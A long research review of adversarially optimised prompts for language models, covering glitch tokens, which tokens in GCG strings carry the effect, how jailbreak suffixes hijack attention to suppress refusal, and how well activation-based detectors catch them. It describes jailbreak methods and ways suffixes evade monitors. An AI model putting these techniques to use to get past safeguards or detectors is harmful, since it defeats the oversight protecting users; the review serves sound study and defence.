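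They found the tokens while developing a way to generate prompts that lead to a chosen completion. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023) explains that they were grouping tokens by the similarity of their embeddings when they noticed strange ones close to the average embedding of the whole vocabulary. Geiping and colleagues also found theirs as a by-product of optimising prompts.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, trace the problem to the way developers build a vocabulary. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces into new tokens. Developers build this vocabulary before they train the model, and often from different text. A string that is frequent in the tokenizer's text gets a token even if it comes from a single file. In the tokenizer of StarCoder2, a code model, several long tokens came from one document that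 repeated a piece of dummy Latin to demonstrate very long variable names in Java. If such a string is rare in the model's training text, the model learns little about its token.

A comparison of two models supports this account. GPT-NeoX 20B was trained on the same text as its tokenizer, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 severely under-trained tokens in it. OLMo v1.7, which used the same tokenizer but was trained on different text, had 178.

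Their method ranks tokens by how little training they seem to have had. In models that keep separate embeddings for reading and writing tokens, they look for reading embeddings of unusually small length. Many developers apply weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at each training step, and a token that never appears has nothing to counteract the shrinkage. In models that share one set of embeddings, they average the vectors of tokens known to be unused, call the result u, and compute a distance for every other token's vector e:

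distance = 1 − (e · u) / (|e| |u|)

A small distance means that a token's vector points in nearly the same direction as the vectors of unused tokens. Land and Bartolo then prompt the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% of tokens. They count a token as confirmed if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more. Testing OLMo's whole vocabulary confirmed 191 tokens, 175 of which were in the most suspicious 2%.

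In Llama 2 7B, 20 of 639 candidate tokens were confirmed. They include "Mediabestanden" and "oreferrer", which independently supports the diagnosis for two of the five recurring tokens. A random string of 20 tokens from Llama 2's vocabulary would contain one of the confirmed tokens only about 1.2% of the time, so their repeated appearance in optimised prompts needs an explanation.

Llama 2 has separate input and output embeddings, so Land and Bartolo chose their candidates from the tokens with the smallest input embeddings. Unusually large embeddings can put a token on GCG's shortlist, but the search must favour these tokens for some other reason. They may help to produce the target, as Geiping and colleagues believe, or they may do so little harm that the search never replaces them. Counting how often they appear can't distinguish between these explanations.

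Glitch tokens also make the prompts look jumbled. "Mediabestanden" is Dutch for "media files", and most of the under-trained tokens in Llama 2 are long non-English words or pieces of them. *From Where Words Come* (2026) reports that variable names and their parts make up 44% of the under-trained tokens in StarCoder2, a code model. What looks to a reader like a Dutch word or a line of code may therefore be a single under-trained token.

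### Whether newer models still have them

In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every vocabulary entry in ten open models, several released in 2026. They asked each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters, and classed the token as a glitch if the model failed any of the three tasks. This definition is very broad, because a model can miscount the letters in a word it otherwise understands. The last column below is calculated from their separate counts for the repetition task.

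| Model | Vocabulary | Failed at least one task | Failed repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 32,000 | 19.5% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,256 | 17.2% | 9.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 13.8% | 8.3% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 13.2% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 248,320 | 11.9% | 6.8% |

Even the figures in the last column are far above the 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary that Land and Bartolo usually found. Differences between the tests probably explain most of the gap. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 tokens in Llama 3 8B, while Tang and colleagues counted 11,733 repetition failures in Llama 3.1 8B, whose vocabulary is the same size. Land and Bartolo's stricter method leaves out tokens that are only part of a character or that ordinary text can never produce, and it requires a near-zero probability over several prompts. Tang and colleagues ran one repetition test on all tokens. Their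 figures show that the problem persists, but not that it has grown.

The evidence for closed models is weaker. Tang and colleagues cite users' accounts of odd behaviour in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, including a bug report about endless repetition. These individual cases don't show how many tokens are affected. Land and Bartolo had earlier found that GPT-4o, despite a new tokenizer, still mishandled some tokens, including several that seemed to come from Chinese advertisements.

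Developers can reduce the number of under-trained tokens. *MUTANT* (2025) compares two tokenizers built from the same text, one of which reserved the last 10% of its vocabulary for multi-word tokens. The one with reserved space had far fewer entries whose embeddings resembled those of unused entries, but the comparison did not test how the models behaved. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) found that appending Estonian tokens to the Llama 3 tokenizer left more of the new tokens under-trained than continuing the original merging process did.

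The same *GlitchPatch* study also includes a rare test of whether glitch tokens have an effect of their own. The researchers replaced each glitch token with several well-trained tokens that spell the same thing, so the text stayed identical, byte for byte. In passages containing glitch tokens, this made the following 32 tokens 3.8% more predictable on average. When the researchers inserted glitch tokens into harmful requests, the models gave unsafe replies to 23.4% of them, and to 6.1% after the replacement. Since the visible characters hadn't changed, the difference must come from the tokens.

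That makes it more plausible that glitch tokens contribute to some optimised prompts. It doesn't show how much they contribute, because the researchers chose and inserted the tokens themselves instead of taking them from a search's output. The size of the effect also seems to depend heavily on the test. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (2026), a study with many of the same researchers, reports an average unsafe rate of 96.36% before any repair.

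### What code or German in a string indicates

A reader who finds code and German in a strange prompt can reasonably suspect that an automated search produced it. The mixture is not a good reason to suspect that the model has a special weakness for either, because searches have also succeeded without code tokens and without any letters.

Recognisable words are sometimes a clue to the target. Pieces of "refund" and "bank details" in a message to a customer-service bot would justify a closer look. The absence of such words proves little, since a string of brackets can make a model reveal its instructions.

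The searches with forbidden tokens also don't show which parts of a finished string matter. GCG can find a working prompt without brackets, but a prompt it found with brackets may stop working once they are deleted. Stripping out punctuation might therefore disable one string but leave the model open to another that a search could build from words. Those searches were also run on a 2023 model, and a newer model might depend more or less on a given kind of token. Finding out what a particular string relies on requires changing that string and running the model again.

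## Finding which tokens carry the effect

To find out which tokens a string relies on, a researcher changes it in small steps and reruns the model after each one. The usual order is to confirm that the string works, delete the tokens it can do without, try replacing those that remain, and then shuffle them. Rakotonirina and colleagues did all of this with 208 ten-token prompts they had found with GCG. They worked mainly on Pythia-6.9B, an open base model (one trained to continue text but not to act as a chatbot). Each prompt made the model produce exactly the same words it had produced after a fragment of Wikipedia text. These continuations averaged 8.4 tokens.

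### Confirming that the string works

The first run should use the token IDs from the search, because the prompt may split into different tokens when pasted as text. It also needs a rule for scoring the output. Rakotonirina and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, and kept a prompt only if the continuation matched the target word for word. Greedy decoding removes chance from the test, so any later change in the output comes from the change to the prompt.

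It also helps to test the model with no string and with random tokens of the same length. If the target appears in either case, there is no effect to locate. This is unlikely with chat models. *Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024) reports that they typically respond to random tokens by complaining that the question makes no sense.

### Deleting tokens

Given a ten-token prompt, the deletion program removes each token in turn, which gives ten prompts of nine tokens, and runs the model on all of them. It keeps one that still produces the same output, choosing at random if there are several, and repeats the process on that prompt. It stops when every further deletion changes the output. This takes at most 54 runs.

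Rakotonirina and colleagues could shorten 73.2% of their prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens each, which removed about 19% of the tokens in the whole set. Digits, punctuation, code and other symbols made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens, compared with 24.1% of those that remained. By these figures, the program deleted about 31% of such tokens and 14% of the words and word pieces. It typically deleted words such as "was", "for" and "The", and tended to keep words such as "British", "King" and "led".

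One of the prompts produced "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." The program deleted "proper", "SP", "184", "Mat" and an unprintable character from that prompt, leaving "pulls", "Ryan", "critics", "embry" and an opening quotation mark. The Wikipedia fragment that led to the same sentence ended in "Robert Humanick of Slant Magazine wrote", followed by a comma and an opening quotation mark.

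If deleting a token changes nothing, the string can do without that token as long as the others are present. When two tokens do the same job, either can be removed but not both, and which one looks necessary depends on the program's random choice. Conversely, a pair of brackets might be removable together when neither can be removed alone, and a program that deletes one token at a time would miss this. Deletion also puts the tokens on either side next to each other, and this may change the output even if losing the token does not.

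Ordinary text also contains tokens that can be deleted without changing the model's continuation. When Rakotonirina and colleagues ran the same program on the original Wikipedia fragments, it deleted 61% of their tokens on average. It could drop "the Government for" from "appealed to the Government for additional funding, a third", and the model still continued with "of which would come from the Treasury." These fragments were about four times as long as the optimised prompts, so they had more tokens to spare, but in 95% of them the program also deleted at least one of the last ten tokens. The deletions reduced many well-formed sentences to telegraphic lists of words, somewhat like optimised prompts.

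### Replacing the tokens that remain

Replacing a token leaves the prompt's length and all its other tokens unchanged, so it tests how much a position depends on its particular token. Rakotonirina and colleagues took the shortened prompts and tried each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens from the Pile in every position, one at a time. They compared each output with the original using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many words and short word sequences two texts share. They counted a changed output as moderately different if it scored at least 0.2, and as strongly different if it scored lower.

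For 76.4% of the tokens, at least one replacement left the output unchanged. The mean number of such substitutes per token was 302.8, about 3% of those tried, but the median was only 15 because a few tokens had a great many. Symbols were easier to replace, with a median of 73.5 substitutes compared with 9 for words and word pieces.

When a token had few substitutes, they tended to be related to it in meaning. The model gave the same output with "Irish" in place of "Ireland", or "Iran" in place of "Tehran". Large sets of substitutes were mostly unrelated word pieces, digits and parts of names. Rakotonirina and colleagues suggest that in some of these cases the continuation depends on having a number or a surname in that position, but not on which one. "Moore", "Brown" and "Smith" would then be interchangeable.

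Replacing a token can change the model's probabilities without changing its output. If the replacement cuts the probability of the next word from 90% to 40%, and no other word is more likely, greedy decoding still gives the same text. The substitutes also come from separate tests, so two that work individually may fail together.

Melamed and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, that optimised prompts depend on all their tokens more than natural prompts do. They replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with a placeholder for unknown text and measured the change in KL divergence, which was generally larger for the optimised prompts. But a single fixed replacement is a poor way to find filler tokens. If 3% of common tokens can replace the average token, an arbitrary substitute will usually fail, even where hundreds of others would work. KL divergence also reflects shifts in probability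 that leave the greedy output unchanged. The two results are compatible if "replaceable" means replaceable by some tokens rather than by any token.

### The four roles

Rakotonirina and colleagues use these tests to sort the tokens into four roles:

| Role | Effect of deleting it | Effect of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Output nearly always changes | Almost every substitute ruins the output |
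| Deletable token | Output stays the same | Not tested |
| Key token | Output changes | A few substitutes work, usually related in meaning |
| Filler token | Output changes | Many unrelated substitutes work |

The line between key and filler tokens is a matter of convenience. In their illustrations, the researchers draw it at 50 substitutes, and tokens with more than that count as fillers. By that standard, 55% of the surviving symbols and 34% of the surviving words and word pieces are fillers, so a reviewer can't separate fillers from key tokens by type alone. A typical ten-token prompt would then contain roughly two deletable tokens, three fillers, four key tokens and the last token.

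The same researchers found that the join between prompt and target looks natural. This fits the special role of the last token, because a base model predicts the first word of its output right after that token. The last token was just as important in the natural Wikipedia fragments, where the contrast with earlier positions was even greater. Other measurements show the same pattern, including the influence scores of Melamed and colleagues, in which one token, often the final punctuation mark, outweighs the rest.

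The pattern also appears in older models that fill a blank instead of continuing a text. Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, used AutoPrompt to find five-token prompts for factual questions. Deleting the last token, which was next to the blank, hurt performance most. This was less expected, because some of these models read the text on both sides of the blank and their design does not favour any position.

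### One prompt through the steps

Pythia-6.9B continues the prompt "stylish 1876 painting escaped creditors Anne decides" with "to sell it to pay off her debts." Rakotonirina and colleagues print the prompt as it stands after the deletion step, so removing any one remaining token would change the continuation.

Replacing tokens supports only part of the obvious reading, in which "painting" supplies the thing to sell, "creditors" the debts, "Anne" the word "her", and "decides" the word "to" that follows it. Replacing "creditors" with "()" removes the debts, as expected, but it also removes the sale, although "painting" is still in the prompt. Anne instead decides "to take a break from her work and go for a walk", and BLEU falls to 0.02. Replacing "Anne" with "Im" gives "to sell it to a wealthy collector", which scores 0.32. This continuation has the sale but no debts, even though "creditors"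 is still in the prompt.

"Creditors" therefore matters a great deal, but the debts in the output also depend on "Anne". Two swaps aren't enough to determine each token's role. Replacing "Anne" with "Im" changes the sentence, but many other substitutes, perhaps other women's names, might leave it intact. The last token, "decides", joins with "to sell" to form ordinary English. Shuffling would probably break that join, but the paper gives no shuffled version of this prompt.

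In other prompts, swapping a token changes only one word of the output. Changing "Phoenix" to "Toronto" turned "the largest city in Arizona" into "the largest city in Canada", and changing "feather" to "bands" turned a single bird into a single band. To see whether such cases were typical, the researchers collected all the replacements that altered exactly one word of the output, about 3% of the total. In 59% of these, the new token was closer in meaning to the new output word than to the old one. For the original token, the figure was 48%. The difference is modest, but it suggests that these prompts work at least partly through the meanings of their individual tokens.

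### Shuffling

Shuffling a prompt changes the order of its tokens without removing any. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that the order of the earlier tokens matters, although they had expected only the last token to depend on its position and the others to work as keywords in any order. They tried ten random orders for each shortened prompt. The average BLEU against the original output was 0.03 when they shuffled every token and 0.06 when they kept the last one in place. The difference was statistically significant, but both scores mean that almost nothing of the original output survived.

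If shuffling a prompt's tokens weakens its effect, that doesn't mean the prompt had a grammar. Many tokens are pieces of words, so shuffling breaks up words as well as phrases. Among neighbouring pairs of tokens that also occur in the Pile, in either order, the prompts used the more common order in 60.5% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This suggests that the prompts contain some short natural sequences, but it is weak evidence for anything longer. Testing for longer sequences would require shuffling whole words or phrases while keeping their tokens together.

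### What random changes do

Cherepanova and Zou changed prompts at random instead of searching for changes that left them working. They used GCG to find 20-token prompts for four chat models, two Llama 2 and two Vicuna. The targets were sentences from Wikipedia, news headlines, corporate emails and a collection of harmful strings. A prompt counted as successful if the reply contained the target word for word.

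Removing or replacing one random token made more than 70% of the successful prompts fail, and changing two or more made over 90% fail. Moving four or more tokens made over 95% fail. In their list of contributions, Cherepanova and Zou report a larger effect for removing one token, with success falling below 20%.

This is compatible with the finding that 73.2% of prompts had at least one token that could be deleted. If about 19% of the tokens in a prompt are deletable, a program that tries them all will often find one, but a single random deletion will break the prompt about four times in five. The result for two tokens also fits. If each random deletion leaves at most 30% of prompts working, two independent deletions would leave at most 9%.

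Removing all the punctuation broke 97% of the prompts, and Cherepanova and Zou propose doing this as a simple defence. The result is weak evidence that punctuation itself matters, because the prompts for Llama 2 were full of it and removing several tokens of any kind breaks most prompts. A fair comparison would delete the same number of other tokens. The defence would also fail against strings made only of words, which Geiping and colleagues found can work.

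Some tokens are visibly related to the target. One Llama 2 prompt contains "thanks" and "change questo deal" ("questo" is Italian for "this"), and it makes the model reply "Thanks for letting me know about the change in this deal." On average, though, only about two of a prompt's 20 tokens also occurred in the target, and prompts that shared more tokens with the target were not significantly more successful. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "ipedia", which never appeared in the targets. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that such tokens point the model towards a kind of text it saw in training. They did not delete or replace these tokens specifically, so this remains a guess based on how often the tokens occur.

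### Where studies disagree about word order

Optimised prompts are more sensitive to word order than handwritten ones, according to Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues (2023) in *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts*. They prompted RoBERTa with ten-token AutoPrompt strings to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On one dataset, shuffling the tokens in these strings cut accuracy from 68.3% to 54.2%, while shuffling a handwritten prompt cut it only from 95.1% to 92.7%.

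The comparison is unfair because the researchers had trained the model on the task with the handwritten prompt but left it unchanged for the AutoPrompt strings. After that training, the model's accuracy hardly depended on the prompt. It was still 94.6% with all of the handwritten prompt's tokens deleted, so unsurprisingly their order made little difference.

Shuffling the AutoPrompt strings lowered accuracy more than deleting any single token, which left it between 59.4% and 65.6% depending on the token's position. The paper's abstract describes the strings as highly sensitive to deletion, but its conclusion describes them as relatively robust to it. On a second dataset, the unmodified strings scored 37.7%. Guessing among the three possible answers would give about 33%, so there was almost no accuracy above chance for shuffling or deletion to remove.

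The five-token factual prompts of 2023 were more fragile, keeping only 23% to 36% of their original accuracy after shuffling. Rakotonirina and colleagues also searched for prompts using BERT and T5 together. These prompts worked better on other models than prompts found with BERT alone, and they depended somewhat less on order, keeping 27.9% of their accuracy after shuffling compared with 23.0%. This smaller loss may simply come from T5, whose own prompts kept 36.0%.

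Melamed and colleagues compared 100 optimised prompts with the natural prompts they imitated. They shuffled the tokens in both and measured which prompt's KL divergence changed more. On the Pythia models and Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the natural prompt was more sensitive to shuffling in nearly every pair. On Mistral, the optimised prompt was usually more sensitive. On Vicuna, they report no significant difference.

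The Pythia result is consistent with the near-zero BLEU scores for shuffled prompts on the same family of models, because it is relative to natural text and the BLEU scores are absolute. Shuffled natural fragments also scored near zero in the BLEU test, at 0.02 compared with 0.03 for shuffled optimised prompts.

Part of the disagreement therefore comes from the studies' different measures. A model can still choose the right label out of three when the prompt is quite damaged, but reproducing a sentence word for word requires an almost intact prompt. The differences between Pythia, Mistral and Vicuna are harder to explain, because Melamed and colleagues used the same measure for all of them. The studies support the claim that token order usually matters, but not the general claim that it matters more for optimised prompts than for ordinary ones.

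### How far the four roles extend

The 208 prompts are a favourable sample. They are short, and Rakotonirina and colleagues discarded every search that failed to reproduce the continuation exactly. The targets were also sentences the model had already produced after ordinary text. Harder targets may need prompts that are structured differently. In Cherepanova and Zou's experiments, the success rate on the smaller Llama 2 chat model was 71% for targets of up to ten tokens but under 10% for those longer than 22, so any collection of successful prompts will over-represent short targets.

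Rakotonirina and colleagues repeated the deletion test on five more models, including one trained to follow instructions. The averages below include prompts that lost no tokens. The Pythia-6.9B figure is calculated from the results above.

| Model | Prompts | Share they could shorten | Average tokens deleted, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,473 | 60% | 1.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 208 | 73.2% | 1.9 |
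| Pythia-12B | 129 | 86% | 2.9 |
| OLMo-1B | 500 | 60% | 1.2 |
| OLMo-7B | 115 | 60% | 1.2 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 104 | 27% | 0.4 |

Prompts for the instruction-trained model had about a third as many deletable tokens as those for OLMo-7B, its base version. This is only one pair of models, but *Mask-GCG* (Mu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) also found few deletable tokens in adversarial strings aimed at three chat models from 2023. On average, only 4.1% of the tokens in 20-token GCG suffixes, and 7.5% in 30-token ones, could be dropped without significantly reducing the attack's success. Most tokens in a string aimed at a chat model therefore probably contribute to its effect, however random they look.

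The last token may also play a different role in a chat model, where the markers that separate the user's message from the reply usually come after an optimised suffix. The suffix's last token then no longer comes directly before the output. Repeating the replacement test with those markers in place would show whether it is still so hard to change.

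## Checking what the model does with such a prompt

Changing a string and rerunning the model shows which tokens matter, but not how the model uses them. The model might process optimised prompts through parts of the network that ordinary text rarely uses, or it might process them like any other badly garbled text, relying on whatever cues remain. Testing which explanation is right requires examining the calculations inside the model.

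### Activations and probes

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token in a prompt and updates these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's list separately. The numbers the model calculates while processing the prompt are its activations. They change with every prompt, whereas the weights stay fixed after training.

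A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. A researcher might run the model on 500 natural prompts and 500 optimised ones, save the layer 10 activations at the last token of each prompt, and fit a logistic regression to tell the two kinds apart. If the probe sorts new prompts correctly, the activations contain information about which kind of prompt the model was given.

A probe that can tell optimised prompts from ordinary text doesn't show that the model uses that information, or that it processes the two kinds of text through separate mechanisms. A probe could probably tell recipes from contracts too, and that wouldn't be evidence of separate mechanisms either.

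### How different the activations are

The evidence for the idea that machine-made prompts take a separate route through the model comes mainly from Kervadec and colleagues, who compared them with handwritten prompts for the same factual questions. They counted a feed-forward unit as active if its value was above zero for more than 20% of the subjects inserted into a prompt. The overlap between two prompts is the number of units active for both, divided by the number active for either. If each prompt activates 100 units and they share 40, the overlap is 40/160, or 25%.

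Prompts of the same kind overlapped by 33% to 66% on average, and prompts of different kinds by 13% to 26%. These ranges include a third kind of prompt, made of vectors that match no token in the vocabulary. The gap may be smaller than it looks, partly because the handwritten prompts for each question were near-paraphrases and so would probably activate similar units. The published pseudocode also compares each prompt with itself, which always gives 100%. If the real program did the same, excluding those comparisons would lower the smallest same-kind figure from 33% to between about 20% and 26%, given six to ten prompts per question. That is within the range for different kinds.

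Their classifiers are stronger evidence. They trained linear classifiers on the activations for some questions and tested them on others, so the classifiers couldn't succeed by recognising words tied to one question. At every layer, accuracy was well above the 50% expected by chance, although about 99.5% of the classifier weights were zero.

Melamed and colleagues tested this more widely in 2025, on 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. They also trained a small model on children's stories and gave it a vocabulary of whole words, so that every token in its prompts would be readable. They searched for garbled twins of natural prompts and kept those with a KL divergence of 10 or less. This left between 532 and 1,156 twins for each open model and 2,043 for the story model.

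At each layer, researchers ranked the activations by how much their averages differed between natural and optimised prompts, then trained a probe on the top few. The probes were highly accurate even with very few activations. They performed close to chance at separating natural prompts from other natural prompts, as they should.

The probes also performed close to chance at separating natural prompts from random ones. This is puzzling because the random prompts, if they were strings of random tokens, should look at least as unlike English as the optimised prompts do. Taken at face value, the result means that the probes detect something specific to optimised prompts rather than oddness in general. The experiment is worth repeating before anyone builds on the result.

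### What the model relies on in each kind of prompt

The same study measured the influence of each token by removing it and calculating the KL divergence between the full prompt p and the shortened one:

influence of token i = KL(p ‖ p without token i)

In the story model, the full stop matters most in the natural sentence "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." It scores 14.80, compared with 7.65 for "Tom" and 2.13 for "played". In the optimised version, which begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw" and ends in "dancers.", the full stop scores 16.23, "Bee" 2.75 and "dancers" 0.74.

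Across the models, nouns were the most common type of token at almost every level of influence, but the most influential token in base models was most often punctuation. Natural prompts also depended mainly on nouns and punctuation, so these scores provide no evidence that the models process optimised and natural prompts differently.

The tokens themselves do differ. For the story model and Pythia-1.4B, whose training text was available, most tokens in the optimised prompts were rarer in that text than those in the natural prompts. Melamed and colleagues also calculated normalised entropy, which measures how evenly a set of prompts uses its tokens:

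normalised entropy = −Σ p(t) log p(t) / log V

Here p(t) is the share of tokens that are token t, and V is the number of different tokens. The result is 1 if every token is equally common. For four different tokens with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, it is 0.68.

| Model | Natural prompts | Optimised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Story model | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.80 | 0.93 |

Natural text scores lower because it repeats a few common words and punctuation marks. Melamed and colleagues suggest that the search may favour rare tokens because they are under-trained, like glitch tokens, and so give the search a stronger signal. A simpler explanation is that the search draws on the whole vocabulary, and most tokens in it are rare. Tokens drawn completely at random would score close to 1.

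### Whether the differences affect the output

If the model processes optimised prompts by a separate route, it should be possible to block that route. Melamed and colleagues tried this by setting to zero the activations that best distinguished optimised prompts from natural ones, then checking how much the model's ten most likely next tokens changed. They expected larger changes for optimised prompts.

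Removing these activations did more damage than removing random ones, but at most layers the damage was about the same for natural and optimised prompts, so there was no clear sign that optimised prompts depend more on the features that distinguish them. The test could still have missed a separate mechanism for processing optimised prompts, because ranking activations by the raw difference in their averages favours those with large values, which may matter for any text.

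Kervadec and colleagues looked for units that were often active for one kind of prompt, rarely active for the others and influential on the output. Only four units in each model met these conditions for machine-made prompts built from real tokens. In the smaller model, these units responded to symbols and many coding terms, such as "handler" and "iterator", while in the larger model they responded to more ordinary words. The researchers tentatively concluded that machine-made prompts use units that are less language-like. But four units is a very small sample, and the researchers didn't switch the units off to see whether the answers changed. They also say they don't know how such units would help produce a correct answer about, say, geography.

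In their results, the overlap between handwritten and machine-made prompts tended to be higher in the larger model. The difference may therefore shrink as models grow, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

Melamed and colleagues also compared the predictions that each layer would make if it were the last. In models trained to follow instructions, the predictions for a prompt and its twin started out similar, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. The convergence is unsurprising, since the researchers had kept only twins that led to similar outputs. The divergence would be more informative if they had also tested ordinary paraphrases, whose predictions may diverge too.

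Both studies provide good evidence that optimised prompts leave recognisable traces in the activations. The evidence for a separate route is much weaker.

### Finding words in the noise

Some direct evidence supports the opposite view, that models read garbled text much as a person might read a damaged page. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) shuffled the words of a readable passage and inserted exclamation marks. They then used a search like GCG to find a string from which two models could reconstruct the original. The resulting strings still looked like a mixture of code, German and English.

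They gave other models these strings followed by questions in plain English. One set of questions was about invented facts, so the models couldn't answer from memory. The other was 100 fairly easy maths problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for models not used in the search.

| Model | Facts: original | Facts: shuffled | Facts: optimised | Maths: original | Maths: shuffled | Maths: optimised |
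|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99 | 29 | 63 | 58 | 18 | 50 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98 | 35 | 65 | 97 | 21 | 41 |
| Llama 3 70B | 97 | 73 | 93 | 100 | 38 | 75 |
| GPT-3.5 | 98 | 73 | 93 | 91 | 32 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 61 | 88 | 95 | 25 | 53 |

Every model did better with the optimised string than with the shuffled text, even though the shuffled text contained all the original words. The search must have added something beyond keywords, perhaps some of the original word order or other cues.

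To find which tokens the models relied on, Duan and colleagues removed one token at a time and measured the change in the final layer's activations. Removing tokens from the original passage tended to change the activations most, and removing the added ones least. The activations for the garbled passage also became more like those for the original once the model had processed the question, which suggests the question helps the model work out how the words fit together.

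This is good evidence that a model can pick out relevant words and ignore much of the rest, but the finding may not apply to strings that share few words with the text they replace. When Duan and colleagues excluded the original words from the search, performance was much worse. Their strings were also built to preserve a meaning, and a string that makes a model ignore its instructions may work quite differently.

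### Strings that suppress refusals

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) partly explain how one such string works. They averaged a chat model's activations over harmful requests and subtracted the average over harmless ones. They call the resulting vector the refusal direction. Adding it to the activations made models refuse even a request to list the benefits of yoga, and removing it made them refuse far less often. Both effects held for 13 open chat models.

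They then took one adversarial suffix for Qwen 1.8B Chat and 128 harmful requests that the model normally refused. They ran each request alone, with the suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. When the request was alone or had the random suffix, the last token's activations pointed strongly in the refusal direction. With the adversarial suffix, the activations were similar to those for harmless requests.

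Arditi and colleagues traced part of this change to attention. Each layer has several attention heads, which draw on earlier tokens separately. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attended to the request. With the adversarial suffix, they shifted towards the suffix and contributed much less. The random suffixes had no such effect, so extra text alone doesn't explain the change. But the researchers tested only one adversarial suffix on one small model, and they don't claim a full explanation.

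In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied the same effect with 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 2B. When they stopped the markers between the suffix and the reply from attending to the suffix, nearly all of the successful attacks failed. Blocking this attention also removed much of the effect of most suffixes when they had already started the reply with an agreement, so the suffix does more than produce an opening such as "Sure".

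They also tested the reverse by copying the attention output at the markers from a successful attack into a failed one that used the same request. In most cases, this made the failed attack succeed.

To measure how much of the attention output comes from the suffix, they split the output into contributions from different tokens. If a is the total output at the last marker and s is the suffix's contribution, then

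dominance of the suffix = (s · a) / |a|²

Suppose s is (3, 1) and everything else contributes (1, −1). The total is (4, 0), so the suffix's dominance is 12/16, or 0.75. The dominance scores of all the tokens add up to 1.

GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other kinds of suffix, including random text, formatting instructions and handwritten jailbreaks. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to have higher dominance, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at layer 20. The relationship held even among attempts the model refused, so it wasn't just a by-product of success.

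These suffixes seem to work through the model's ordinary attention mechanism, but they use it to an unusual degree. This explanation doesn't cover every optimised string, since the model's attention stayed mainly on the request with the prefixes that worked for Eddoubi and colleagues.

Ben-Tov and colleagues used their finding to build a defence. They took the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's tokens to the markers and reduced their contributions to a tenth. On prompts chosen so that about 60% succeeded without the defence, the success rate fell to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen 2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. Scores on two general benchmarks fell by 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points. The suffixes came from searches on undefended models, so the results don't show how well the defence would work against a search designed to get around it.

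### Detectors that read activations

Melamed and colleagues suggest that a model provider could use a probe at a middle layer to flag optimised prompts before the model finishes processing them. They don't report a false positive rate. Their natural prompts came from instruction collections and Wikipedia text, but real users also paste in error logs, damaged files and messages in several languages. A provider would need to know how often the probe flags those.

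More is known about detectors trained for a different task, recognising harmful requests. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that read a model's internals, including a linear probe, against twelve kinds of jailbreak. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of a curated collection of harmless instructions, then counted how many harmless prompts from real users it flagged.

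The rate for the linear probe was 12% to 20%, depending on the model. For MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, it was 12% to 27%. Chance alone could have raised the rate to about 9%, because the threshold was based on only 200 prompts, but most results were higher.

Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false positive rate close to its target, but the detectors then missed more attacks. These are the linear probe's results, with detection rates averaged over the twelve kinds of jailbreak:

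| Model | False positives with curated 5% threshold | Attacks detected, curated 5% threshold | Attacks detected, real-user 5% threshold | Attacks detected, real-user 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

The 41.6% for Llama 3 was the highest average any of the four detectors achieved on any model at the 1% threshold. A provider that can tolerate only one false alarm per hundred harmless prompts would therefore miss most of these attacks.

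MTK had mixed results on optimised suffixes. With the real-user 5% threshold, it caught 88% to 95% of GCG prompts on three models and 43% on Llama 2, where there were only 42 to test. It did much worse on another attack, which combines a fixed template with an optimised suffix. Of 850 such prompts, each with a different harmful request, it caught 11% on Llama 2 and under 1% on Llama 3. After Tehabsim and colleagues removed the suffix, it caught 94% on Llama 2 and 97% on Llama 3.

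On those two models, the suffix made a harmful request harder to detect. This fits the finding that a suffix can make the activations for a harmful request resemble those for a harmless one, although MTK doesn't measure the refusal direction. On the original version of this attack, a filter that measured perplexity over short stretches of text caught every prompt on three of the four models, so checking activations is not always better than checking text.

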